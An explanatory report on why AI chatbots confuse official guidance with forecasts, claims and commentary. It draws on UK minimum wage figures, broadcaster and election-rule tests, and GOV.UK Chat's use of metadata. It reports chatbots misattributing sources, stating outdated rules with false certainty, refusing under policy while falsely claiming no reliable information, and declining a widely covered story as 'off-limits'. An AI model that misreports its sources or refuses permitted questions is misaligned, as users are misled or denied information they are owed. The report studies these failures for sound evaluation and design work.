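# When an AI system cannot tell official guidance from analysis: refusing to answer and passing the question to a person

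## What has to be told apart, and why it is hard

Many people now ask AI chatbots about taxes, benefits, voting and health. The replies rest on documents of very different standing. A tax authority, for example, publishes both instructions for filling in a return and forecasts of how much a tax will raise. Ministers make speeches about the tax, and accountants and newspapers comment on it. A chatbot may draw on any of these and use the same tone for all of them, so the user cannot tell whether a sentence is a rule, a forecast or an opinion.

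Sometimes an AI system cannot tell whether a document is official guidance or analysis. It can then hold back some or all of the answer, or pass the question to a person. But a service that holds back on every doubtful question soon becomes useless, and staff time is expensive, so it is better to sort the documents first and use these measures only for those the system still cannot classify.

### Five kinds of text

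The British minimum wage offers an example of each kind. Employers in the UK must pay a minimum hourly rate that depends on the worker's age and whether they are an apprentice. The rate for people aged 21 and over is called the National Living Wage. All the rates change on 1 April each year.

Law is the text that binds people: acts of parliament, the regulations that ministers make under them, and the rulings of courts. New minimum wage rates need new regulations, and each House of Parliament has to approve the draft, as the heading of *The National Minimum Wage (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) shows. For the April 2026 rates, ministers laid the draft on 2 February and the Commons approved it on 2 March. On 17 March, two weeks before the rates took effect, Lord Leong, a government whip, asked the Lords to approve it too, in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Minimum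 Wage (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026).

Official guidance is text, currently in force, in which a responsible public body tells people what the rules are or what to do. For example, the British government's website, GOV.UK, has a page called *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates*, with a table of hourly rates and a contact for anyone who thinks an employer is paying too little. Guidance can depart from the law, but few workers read regulations, and guidance is the nearest thing to the law that most people will act on.

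Public bodies also publish official analysis, meaning research, statistics, forecasts and evaluations that inform people without instructing them. The Low Pay Commission, an independent public body that advises the government on the minimum wage, produces a good deal of it. On the day the 2026 rates took effect, it published *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026), which estimates how many jobs the new rates would affect and where the adult rate might go next.

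An official claim is an assertion by a government or a politician in a speech, a press release or something similar. On 28 October 2026, John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that his was "A Budget built on fiscal discipline" (Healey 2026, *Budget 2026 speech*). The transcript is excellent evidence that Healey described the Budget that way, but no evidence that the description is true.

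Commentary is anything from people who do not speak for the responsible body. For example, Cominetti (2026), in *It's good to be flexible*, a post for the Resolution Foundation think tank, praised the Commission for its caution over the 2027 rates. Commentary also includes news reports, such as Alencar's (2026) *Healey to 'increase minimum wage by 3.9 per cent'*, and trade press articles, such as Actuarial Post's *3.9% rise in Living Wage boosting pension contributions*. Commentary can be as good as official text. Cominetti is a specialist and the post is careful, but no employer can point to it as the reason for paying a particular wage.

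To keep these kinds of text apart, a system needs to attach an authority label to each passage it holds. The label records what kind of text the passage is, who issued it, and when and where it applies.

### A question about April 2027

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in early December 2026, what the minimum wage will be in April 2027. One page on GOV.UK, "Minimum wage rates for 2027" by the Low Pay Commission, matches the question almost word for word. GOV.UK files it under the document type "research", which is separate from "guidance". The site's search index holds 18,102 research pages and 25,436 guidance pages, according to the *Document type* page for each. The Commission's page is the first example listed for research.

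The filing is correct, because the Low Pay Commission describes the page as its advice to the government on the April 2027 rates, and advice does not set a rate. But the title suggests something firmer, and the previous year's page, *Minimum wage rates for 2026*, included both the Commission's letter of advice and a table of the rates the government announced after accepting that advice in full, all under one label.

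The 2027 page was online by 29 October, when Cominetti linked to it for the 5.7 per cent rise that would have kept the adult rate at two-thirds of median hourly earnings, the government's main reference point for the rate. EconoTimes' *UK National Living Wage to Rise 3.9% to £13.21, Below LPC Benchmark* (2026) gives the resulting rate as £13.44 an hour. The Commission judged the labour market too weak for that rise and recommended a smaller one, so £13.44 will not be the adult rate.

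Other numbers lie close by. A search for "living wage" can also bring up MoneySavingExpert's *Real living wage to increase to at least £14.10 an hour* (2026), which concerns a voluntary scheme for employers. Its name differs by one word from that of the legal rate. Someone searching in the autumn of 2026 could have met at least these figures:

| Hourly figure | What it is | Source | Kind of text |
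|---|---|---|---|
| £12.71 | The adult minimum from April 2026 | *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates* | Official guidance, in line with the law |
| £13.18 | April 2026 estimate of two-thirds of median earnings | Low Pay Commission | Official analysis |
| £13.20 | A slightly wrong figure for the 2027 rate | Alencar; Actuarial Post | Commentary |
| £13.21 | The adult rate announced for April 2027 | *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates* | Official guidance, published ahead of the date |
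| £13.44 | Later estimate of two-thirds of median earnings | EconoTimes | Commentary, reporting official analysis |
| £14.10 | The lowest "real living wage", which is voluntary | MoneySavingExpert | Commentary |

The figure the user needs is £13.21. Healey announced the new rates on 28 October, and IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases But with Smaller Rises* (2026) reported the next day that the government had approved a 3.9 per cent rise in every rate from 1 April 2027. GOV.UK's guidance already includes the new rates.

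In December, £13.21 is a rate that the government has announced and GOV.UK has published, but it is not yet law. The regulations in force set the adult rate at £12.71. If ministers keep to the previous round's calendar, they will lay the new draft regulations in February 2027 and Parliament will vote in March. Parliament seems unlikely to reject them, so a careful answer can mention in half a sentence that the new rate still needs approval.

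A good answer might read: "From 1 April 2027 the minimum wage for people aged 21 and over is due to rise from £12.71 to £13.21 an hour. It will be £11.27 for ages 18 to 20, and £8.31 for under-18s and for apprentices who are under 19 or in their first year. The government has announced these rates and GOV.UK lists them, but Parliament has to approve the regulations that give them legal effect."

A bad answer might read, "According to official government guidance, the minimum wage from April 2027 is £13.18 an hour." It is short and fluent and names an official source, and nothing in it would prompt a user to check it.

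### Two ways for an answer to fail

That bad answer has the wrong number and the wrong description of where the number comes from. The two faults can occur separately.

Wrong content is the familiar kind of error. Alencar reported two days before the Budget that the adult rate would be £13.20, and Actuarial Post used the same figure to introduce a comment from the pensions company Aegon. A rise of 3.9 per cent on £12.71 is £13.2057, so somebody probably rounded down. A chatbot that repeats £13.20 and credits it to the trade press describes its source accurately but still gives the user a figure that is a penny an hour too low.

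The other fault is to report the content correctly but misdescribe its standing. "The Low Pay Commission has set the 2027 rate at £13.21" gives the right number, but the Commission can only recommend a rate, not set one. The error does little harm here because the government agreed with the recommendation. It would do more harm in a year when ministers had received the advice but not yet decided.

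Presenting a forecast as a rule is the more serious version. Suppose a user asks in May 2026 what the adult minimum wage will be in April 2027, and a chatbot replies that it will be £13.18. That figure is the Low Pay Commission's central estimate, but the Commission also gave a range of £13.02 to £13.34, which it called illustrative. It was estimating what the two-thirds benchmark would require, not predicting the government's decision, and it said that its recommendation would also depend on jobs, prices and the wider economy and was "not purely formulaic". The chatbot's reply leaves all of this out. An employer who entered £13.18 in the payroll system and never checked it again would underpay each adult on the minimum by 3p an hour from April, or about £62 a year for a 40-hour week.

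If the final rate had turned out to be £13.18, the May answer would still have been faulty, because nobody had decided the rate yet. A tester who compared only the numbers would have marked it correct. That is a reason to check content and standing separately, and arguably to worry more about standing, because a user who is told that £13.18 is the rate, rather than an estimate, won't know to check again in the autumn.

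Official guidance can itself cause this mistake. GOV.UK's table has a row for April 2026 and a row for April 2027, both under the heading "Current rates". A system that relied on the heading could tell a worker in December 2026 that an employer already owes the April 2027 rate of £13.21.

### How the standing of a text gets lost

Many services of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from the passages found. The builder first cuts every document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and stores them in an index. For each question, the search software scores the passages by how closely they match it, in wording or in meaning, and sends the best few to the model with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model can therefore use a page published last week, after its training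 ended. But the search ranks passages by relevance, and a forecast of the 2027 minimum wage is about as relevant to a question about that wage as the rule that sets it.

Cutting a document into passages can also separate a figure from its label and its warning. In the Low Pay Commission's April report, the words "Research and analysis" are at the top of the page, far from the estimate. The summary gives the £13.18 figure with its range but without the warning that it is illustrative. The figure appears again further down, with the warning in the next paragraph. A system that cuts between paragraphs can give the model the number without the warning, and the model then has little to go on except a confidently stated figure from a public body.

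A GOV.UK address does not show that a passage is official guidance, because the government puts nearly everything it publishes on that site. *Choose a content type*, the instructions for civil servants who publish there, covers guidance, press releases, ministers' speeches, consultations and statistics. The type for speeches also includes articles by ministers. A system that treated everything on GOV.UK as official guidance would give Healey's line about fiscal discipline the same standing as the table of wage rates.

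GOV.UK's own document types are a much better clue, but they depend on the judgement of the people who assign them. Departments decide which type suits their specialist content, under instructions not to choose one for its looks. A filter that admitted only GOV.UK addresses would also wrongly discard guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on disputes at work, because Acas publishes it on its own website.

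### Declining, pointing elsewhere and handing over

When a system does not simply answer, it can do several different things, and everyday speech lumps most of them together as "refusing".

Abstention means declining to answer all or part of a question because the system estimates that its answer would probably be unreliable. In May 2026 this was the right response to the central part of the April 2027 question, though a system could still have given the £12.71 rate then in force and reported the Commission's estimate as an estimate. By December the same reply would be a failure, because GOV.UK's guidance includes the new rate. Needless abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers itself, and makes people look elsewhere for information it already had.

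A policy refusal can look identical on the screen. The system declines because a rule forbids an answer, even if it could answer well. For example, the operator of a payroll chatbot might forbid it to discuss any rate that is not yet in force. The chatbot would then decline the April 2027 question even with GOV.UK's table at the top of its search results, and would keep declining until the operator changed the rule. If it displays the message "could not find reliable information", the reason it gives is false.

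In a referral, the system tells the user which page, office or helpline to consult but does not pass the question on. For a question about rates for April 2027, it would name GOV.UK's page of rates. For a worker who suspects underpayment, it would name Acas, as GOV.UK does. A referral can accompany an abstention, a policy refusal or a full answer. The user still has to follow it up, and has to explain the problem again to anyone they contact.

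Escalation passes the question to a person who is responsible for answering or reviewing it. For example, a 20-year-old apprentice might finish the first year of training in mid-April 2027, which raises their minimum wage from £8.31 to £11.27. If the employer asks which rate applies to a pay period that straddles the date, a system might find both figures and remain unsure. It could send the question to an adviser, along with the passages it had found. Unlike a referral, this makes someone responsible for replying to the employer.

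## How the failure shows in answers

The faulty minimum wage answers above are invented, but real examples are easy to find. Since late 2024, broadcasters, election researchers and consumer groups have asked public chatbots thousands of questions and graded the answers. Most of these tests mainly check whether the content is right, but a few also check how the answers describe their sources.

### A test by 22 broadcasters

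The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the most detailed of these tests, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, broadcasters put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The test involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers, without knowing which assistant had written them, on accuracy, sourcing, missing context, the line between opinion and fact, and any opinions the assistant had added. They counted an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the user.

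Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent. These answers cited pages that did not support them, cited nothing, or made claims about their sources that nobody could check. In 6 per cent, the answer seriously blurred opinion and fact or credited an opinion to the wrong person. The study found a milder version in another 17 per cent, bringing the total to nearly a quarter of all answers.

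The study does not measure how often chatbots mistake official analysis for official guidance. Its 6 per cent figure comes closest to measuring how often they misdescribe the standing of a text, but it could miss this error. A public body's forecast is not an opinion, so an answer that presented a forecast as a rule could pass the question about opinion and fact. The error might then be counted under accuracy, or not at all. The chatbots were also answering questions about news, not about what people owe or can claim.

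The sourcing figure has a different weakness. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. In 54 per cent of its answers, Gemini did something like writing "according to" the broadcaster while linking to another site or to nothing. No other assistant did so in more than 4 per cent. The EBU suspects that the request may have caused this. Without Gemini, the rate of significant sourcing problems falls from 31 to about 18 per cent. Someone who asks a plain question may therefore see fewer false attributions. But a builder who instructs a model to answer from official sources is making much the same request, and the model may write "according to official guidance" without any guidance to support the claim.

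The BBC had run an earlier round by itself in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over six months. Among the BBC's answers, the share that significantly confused opinion with fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent. That looks like real progress, perhaps more so because the second round used free versions of three assistants instead of paid ones. But the samples were small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, so 3 per cent is about seven answers. The broadcasters also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, which left out some of the fast-moving stories that assistants handle worst.

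The BBC's result does not carry over to other broadcasters either. In the 2025 round, the rate of problems with distinguishing opinion from fact ranged from 1 per cent at one broadcaster to 17 per cent at another, on the same 30 questions. Answers may be worse in some languages, or journalists in some newsrooms may rate more strictly. The study cannot separate these explanations, although its central team briefed all the raters and checked their work.

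The companies have since replaced the models that gave all these answers, so the 45 per cent figure is out of date as a measure of today's chatbots. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted it in July 2026, alongside a survey in which 10 per cent of people said they used chatbots for news. The examples remain useful because they show what to look for.

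### How answers misdescribe their sources

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the errors the journalists found into types, with a definition and examples for each. Several types concern the standing of a source and have close equivalents in answers to questions about tax or benefits.

An AI system can state an interviewee's view as fact. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot replied that membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra, but the answer did not say that the judgement was a politician's. Readers have good reason to open the source when an answer calls something the best without saying whose view that is.

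AI systems also repeat governments' claims without attribution. Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those its trading partners applied, taking account of subsidies, taxes and regulations. This was the White House's account of its method, and the Radio-Canada journalist pointed out that several economists had refuted it. Adding "the White House says" would have fixed the answer. An unattributed claim like this is harder to spot than Vondra's praise for NATO, because a description of a formula sounds technical and neutral.

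Chatbots do reject some government claims. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on propaganda from China, Iran and Russia (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. One plausible reason for the difference from the tariff answer is that a chatbot can find fact-checks of well-known propaganda, but there may be none for a ministry's dry account of its own policy.

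Answers can also name the wrong speaker. Gemini told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that "critics, including SVT" thought Viktor Orbán's reforms had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions, but SVT had only reported that criticism. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to fires in Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. When asked about bird flu, Gemini cited a consensus from "BBC News and other health authorities", wrongly describing the broadcaster as a health authority.

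In each case the answer credits the publisher with what someone else said. The same mistake would be more serious with a government website. Departments publish summaries of what companies and campaigners told them in consultations, and an answer that credited those views to the department would present a lobbyist's request as official policy.

Satire shows most clearly how a respectable web address can mislead an AI system. When Radio France, a reputable public broadcaster, asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini offered a comic segment from one of Radio France's own programmes as evidence. A filter that accepted Radio France as a trusted source would have let the segment through, just as a filter for GOV.UK addresses lets through ministers' speeches. Perplexity used De Speld, a Dutch satirical news site, to answer the same question and did not mention that it was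 satire.

An AI system can also mistake a source's silence for a denial. Perplexity found nothing about the salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not made one. It made a related mistake when it told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, which the law neither permits nor forbids. Users of public services are likely to meet this error often, because guidance pages cover common cases and leave out rare ones. For example, students may be able to claim a benefit even if the page about it does not mention them.

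The closest example to the £13.18 minimum wage answer is one about the earthquake in Myanmar. The United States Geological Survey, a government scientific agency, published an early official analysis that estimated the possible death toll as a set of probabilities. When asked how many people had died, Perplexity gave the Italian broadcaster Rai the range of 10,000 to 100,000 and added that the figures lacked official confirmation. That caveat describes the wrong kind of doubt, because it suggests a count that somebody still has to confirm. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE, commenting on a similar answer from Gemini, explained that the agency's model had given a 35 per cent probability of a toll in that range.

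In consumer advice, an AI system can present a sensible precaution as a legal duty. The British consumer organisation Which? asked several AI tools whether a traveller needs insurance. ChatGPT replied that insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without internal border checks. Which? pointed out that the requirement applies to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not need. Buying insurance would do little harm, but a chatbot that makes this mistake can also invent a legal requirement that costs more to meet.

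### Old rules given as current

Questions about election rules are a harder test than news questions, because the rules differ between US states and change between elections. These questions are also much closer to the tax and benefits questions a public service has to answer.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, tested six chatbots in June 2026. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask and five based on false or disputed claims, such as fraud with postal votes. They put every question to each chatbot in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Before marking the answers to the ordinary questions, they used official sources to write a full correct answer to each, including deadlines, exceptions and expected changes.

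Twenty-nine per cent of the English answers to the ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Sixteen per cent got the main point right but left out something a voter would need. About 6 per cent were outdated, and about 6 per cent were inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent of its answers accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61 per cent. Every chatbot did worse in Spanish, where only 55 per cent of answers were accurate and complete. Most of the extra failures were omissions.

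The outdated answers matter most here, because many of them repeated rules that had once been correct. In Arizona, election officials contact a voter whose signature on a postal ballot does not match their records, and the voter then has until a set deadline to fix the problem. Five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline of five business days after the election, but the law for 2026 allows five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday 3 November, so a voter who trusted the chatbots could have responded on Tuesday the 10th, two days after the real deadline of Sunday the 8th.

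Chatbots made similar errors about Minnesota and Pennsylvania. They often told Minnesotans that the witness for an absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although since 2024 any adult US citizen can be the witness. For Pennsylvania, every chatbot wrongly said, in at least one language, that officials could reject a ballot merely because the envelope was undated or misdated. A court ruling in 2025 had ended that practice.

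De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between citing government websites and avoiding such mistakes. Government pages made up 95 per cent of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38 per cent of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate chatbots. Answers with no citations were much worse, and only a third were complete. Six chatbots are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern makes sense, because looking something up helps, while a government address does not show whether the guidance on a page is still in force. The researchers urge election officials to remove old pages and PDFs, since chatbots can find those too.

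The researchers also describe a pattern of "false certainty", in which chatbots gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed. A test can easily miss this problem if it only asks about a rule directly. Utah, for example, asks postal voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about that rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those 9 explained what happens without it.

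The 29 per cent is not a national error rate, because the researchers picked states with recent changes, lawsuits or controversies. They asked each question only once, although chatbots can answer differently from one attempt to the next. They also reached five of the six models through the connections that software developers use, not through the apps that voters see, which may have extra election safeguards.

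A later test used more familiar products. In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots, including Google's AI search results, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's coverage, reports that 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 per cent had errors that could mislead a voter. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

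News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported a much higher failure rate, from a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care and foreign affairs to four chatbots. Answers about elections failed 90 per cent of the time. But an answer could fail on bias or choice of sources as well as accuracy, and only 36 per cent contained a factual error. The gap between 90 per cent and the figures of 45, 29 and 13.9 per cent is mostly due to different definitions of failure.

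British tests have found similar weaknesses. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked repeated answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The second error comes from losing the "where" in an authority label, just as the Arizona error comes from losing the "when". The Open Data Institute (ODI) built a test of more than 22,000 questions from GOV.UK, tried 11 models on it, and warned that their uneven performance undermined trust.

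False information in the question makes matters worse, at least when the error is mundane. In the election study, the chatbots rejected the false or misleading claim in 91 per cent of English answers to the five loaded questions per state. Which? put a less conspicuous error, a wrong allowance of £25,000, into a question about money. TechRound reported that two tools accepted the figure and gave guidance that could have led the user to break the tax authority's rules. Claims of election fraud have attracted years of fact-checking, but a wrong allowance looks like an ordinary detail, and it is the kind of mistake that users of a tax service will make.

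None of these ratings measures what happens to the people who read the answers. Some evidence is worrying. Journalists in the EBU study sometimes needed several hours to check one answer, and Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* notes that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of error. But *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a more encouraging experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). People who researched four political issues with a chatbot came away believing more true statements and fewer false ones, and they gained as much as people who used a search engine. This is reassuring about general political knowledge, but less so about deadlines and allowances, where one wrong detail can lead to a lost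 vote or a fine.

### Answering almost everything

The assistants in the EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (a total that includes the broadcasters' local questions). That is 0.5 per cent, down from 3 per cent in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard found a steeper fall on questions about false news stories, from 31 per cent unanswered in August 2024 to none a year later, which it linked to chatbots' new ability to search the web.

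One company's rules probably explain a good part of the old refusal rate, so the older refusals do not really show that chatbots used to recognise their limits and no longer do. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the BBC's first round. Before the UK election of July 2024, Gemini had often declined questions about the election while ChatGPT and Perplexity generally answered, according to Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*.

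The few refusals in 2025 do not look much like caution about evidence. The EBU toolkit describes two, neither of which counts as abstention. Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that one of the country's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits". NRK had covered the story extensively, so this was a policy refusal, not a lack of sources. Copilot also told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that it would check, but never answered.

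The 2026 election study seems to show the same readiness to answer. Its marking scheme had a separate category for declining to answer, but complete and flawed answers add up to 100 per cent of the English total, which leaves almost no room for refusals.

A low refusal rate is not a fault in itself. The EBU chose questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something, so a sound answer was usually possible. When three assistants named Francis as pope weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him, they should have read a current page rather than declined to answer. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death, so a simple check for contradictions could have caught the error.

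Other questions had no settled answer. Training encourages assistants to reply anyway, and that habit did more damage on these questions. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap in the evidence with explanation when the accurate reply was "we don't know". The study did not count how many faulty answers were of this kind and how many needed only a better reading of the sources. A service has to tell the two apart, because abstaining more often would help when there is no settled answer but would only hide a poor reading of the sources.

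## Labelling each source by its authority

Some of the faulty answers in these tests went wrong at the search stage, when the software found a passage that didn't show who had written it, when, or for which part of the country. A builder can fix part of this by giving every passage an authority label when it enters the index and sending the label to the model with the text.

If sources are labelled before anyone asks a question, staff can check the labels, correct them and count the mistakes. Users also don't have to wait while a model works out each passage's standing.

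### What a label records

Six fields would prevent most of the errors about standing described so far.

| Field | What it records | An error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The body responsible for the text | Writing that the Low Pay Commission "set" a wage it can only recommend |
| Kind of text | Law, official guidance, official analysis, official claim or commentary | Giving the £13.18 estimate as the legal minimum |
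| Dates in force | When a rule starts and, if known, ends | Telling a worker in December that April's rate is already due |
| Replacement | Whether a newer text has replaced this one, and which | Giving Arizona voters the old deadline for fixing a signature |
| Jurisdiction | Where the text applies | Giving a user in Scotland a rule for England |
| Speaker | Whose words or views the passage reports | Crediting a broadcaster with criticism it only reported |

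The issuer and the speaker are often different, as in a department's summary of the replies to a consultation.

Labels may need to distinguish between types of guidance. *Publications*, part of the instructions for civil servants who publish on GOV.UK, separates statutory guidance, which "relevant users must follow", from other guidance, which offers advice. Recording the difference helps the model choose between "must" and "should", a choice ChatGPT got wrong on travel insurance.

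Dates are the easiest field to fill in wrongly, because a web page has a date of first publication and a date of last update, and the rule may take effect on neither. GOV.UK publishers can even change the date of first publication, for example when the same text appeared earlier on another site. The label should hold the rule's own start and end dates, and the software should compare them with today's date whenever a question arrives. A label that said only "current" or "not yet current" would go out of date, since the £13.21 minimum wage takes effect on 1 April 2027 even if nobody edits the page that day.

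### How GOV.UK Chat uses metadata

The easiest source for these fields is the publisher's metadata, the information stored about each page, such as its type, its dates and the organisation behind it. GOV.UK Chat is a well-documented service that relies on this metadata. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, built the chatbot to answer questions from the site's own pages. It opened to users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026, when the app had 563,000 registered users, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

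DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the science and technology department published in October 2025, describes a first step that filters the site's more than 700,000 pages down to about 100,000. The filter uses metadata to remove whole documents of types likely to contain personal data. Its secondary purpose is to remove content unsuitable for a chatbot. A page can therefore pass for reasons that have little to do with its authority, although GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a later account by the team, adds that the filtering also favours authoritative and up-to-date sources.

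Chat then updates its index as the site changes. Whenever a department publishes or edits a page, GOV.UK's publishing system sends Chat a copy. Chat checks that the page is in English, has a supported format and is still live, according to *Message Queue consumption* in the developers' manual. If the page fails any check, Chat deletes anything it had stored from that address. A page that a department withdraws should therefore soon disappear from Chat's sources.

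Pages that pass go through a splitter, which cuts them at their headings and subheadings and keeps the headings with each piece. This produces about 700,000 passages, or seven per page. The total matches the original number of pages only by coincidence. Passages often lose meaning without their headings. For example, a line that gives a rate of £8.31 is useless to the model, and possibly harmful, without the heading that limits it to apprentices.

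When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning, then adjusts their order by document type. GDS staff reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and worked out the weights with content design specialists. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecast matches a question with a score of 0.90 and a guidance page matches with 0.85. If research has a weight of 0.7 and guidance a weight of 1, multiplying each score by its weight gives 0.63 for the forecast and 0.85 for the guidance page, which moves to the top.

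Giving official guidance more weight cannot help when there is no guidance on the question. In May 2026, the Low Pay Commission's estimate was the best match for a question about the April 2027 wage, and no sensible weight would have changed that. The model still needs a label showing that the passage is an estimate.

In its last step before writing, Chat passes each passage to the model as a structured record that includes the page's description and the headings above the passage. A builder could add an authority label to that record as six more entries.

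### Turning document types into labels

GOV.UK's metadata already separates guidance from research at two levels. The site's *Document type* page for guidance lists the type in a group named "guidance", inside a larger one named "guidance_and_regulation". The *Document type* page for research lists a "research" group inside "research_and_statistics". GDS also publishes a small piece of software, *govuk_document_types*, that returns the groups for any type, and a programmer could use it to produce a first set of labels in an afternoon.

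The individual types are safer to use than the larger groups. For example, the group "policy_and_engagement" holds policy papers, consultations, case studies and impact assessments. An impact assessment estimates the effects of a proposed law, so it is official analysis. A policy paper explains the government's position, so much of it consists of official claims. A single label for the group would be wrong for a large part of it.

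A builder also has to check that the software can include or exclude individual document types. Many GOV.UK pages share a technical format called "publication", which covers research and several other types. The manual for Chat lists as a known issue that the software must index all the types in a format or none, and says a fix would be trivial. GDS may since have fixed this, because *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?*, updated in July 2026, describes a command that lists the document types in use. Anyone who inherits such a system should run the equivalent command before trusting a claim that the index contains only guidance.

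### Where metadata fails

Some pages are filed under an unexpected document type. GOV.UK's *Document type* page for policy papers gives a total of 15,354, and its examples include "UK visa fees" and the list of banned terrorist organisations, which people consult to find out what the rules are. The examples also include the Budget 2026 document and a ten-year plan for the health service. A filter that treats all policy papers alike therefore cannot keep the visa fees without also admitting the government's case for its own Budget.

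The Low Pay Commission's home page uses the type "policy paper" for a report on the criteria for raising the wage target beyond two-thirds of median earnings. GOV.UK defines a policy paper as a publication that explains the government's position, but the Commission is independent and can only advise. Checking the issuer field would catch this mistake, which is a good reason to fill in all the fields instead of relying on the type.

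One page can also hold several kinds of text, as the Low Pay Commission's page on the 2026 rates does. If the label copies the page's type, which is research, the model may treat a settled rate as an estimate. That is less dangerous than treating an estimate as a settled rate, but it could lead a chatbot to hedge about a wage that employers must pay.

Quoted opinion causes a similar problem. GOV.UK's examples of research include "Earned settlement: Consultation findings", and consultation findings mostly report what other people think. The research type also includes work that is independent of government. Independent reports, which the government commissions and outsiders write, have a separate type. In all these cases the metadata identifies the publisher correctly, but a model could still attribute an outsider's recommendation to the government.

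The page containing a document's text does not always show what type of document it is. A GOV.UK publication usually has a landing page with a title and summary, and the full document is an attachment. If the attachment is a web page, its type is "html_publication", and the *Document type* page for that type puts it in the group "other" under every scheme that sorts pages by purpose. A system that reads only the attachment therefore cannot determine the document's standing from its type. The builder has to program the system to copy the type from the landing page.

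### Old pages that still look official

The worst failures probably come from outdated pages. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK. An AI summary gave the fee as £40 by post or £13 online. The fees for registering a company had risen to £124 and £100 on 1 February 2026, and the main guidance page had the new figures. The AI system had found an old, unmaintained GOV.UK page, which matched the question better than the correct page because it mentioned charities.

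Neither that page's type nor its address would have revealed the problem. Di Tunno and Starr, who work at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), looked for similar cases. They searched for pages of a type meant to be up to date that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in the same period, and found 150. Hardly anyone had read these pages, but an AI system can still retrieve them because it searches by meaning, regardless of popularity.

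DBT's *Content isn’t static* (2026) describes why such pages survive. When the department tried to find the owners of old content, many of the people it contacted did not immediately recognise a page as theirs, even when they knew the subject. They were wary of removing something a colleague might once have had a reason to publish, so the page usually stayed online.

Even when a department does act, the warning may not reach the model. When a department withdraws a page, the text stays at the same address under a banner marking it as no longer current. According to *Retire outdated content*, GOV.UK's own search then ignores the page, but Google can still find it. GOV.UK Chat avoids this problem by checking for withdrawn pages. A chatbot that searches the open web has no such check, and if its software cuts the page into passages, the banner may end up in a different passage from the rule.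 DBT chose to redirect its 150 pages instead of withdrawing them, partly because people in its user research had skipped past the banners.

GOV.UK has another banner, called history mode, for material from a previous government. It is a weak sign that a text is out of date. *History Mode* explains that the banner appears on content marked as political once the government that published it has ended. Speeches, press releases and policy papers often qualify, but ordinary guidance does so only in special cases, such as when a minister is associated with the page. A press release from the present government carries no banner, even if it gives last year's fee.

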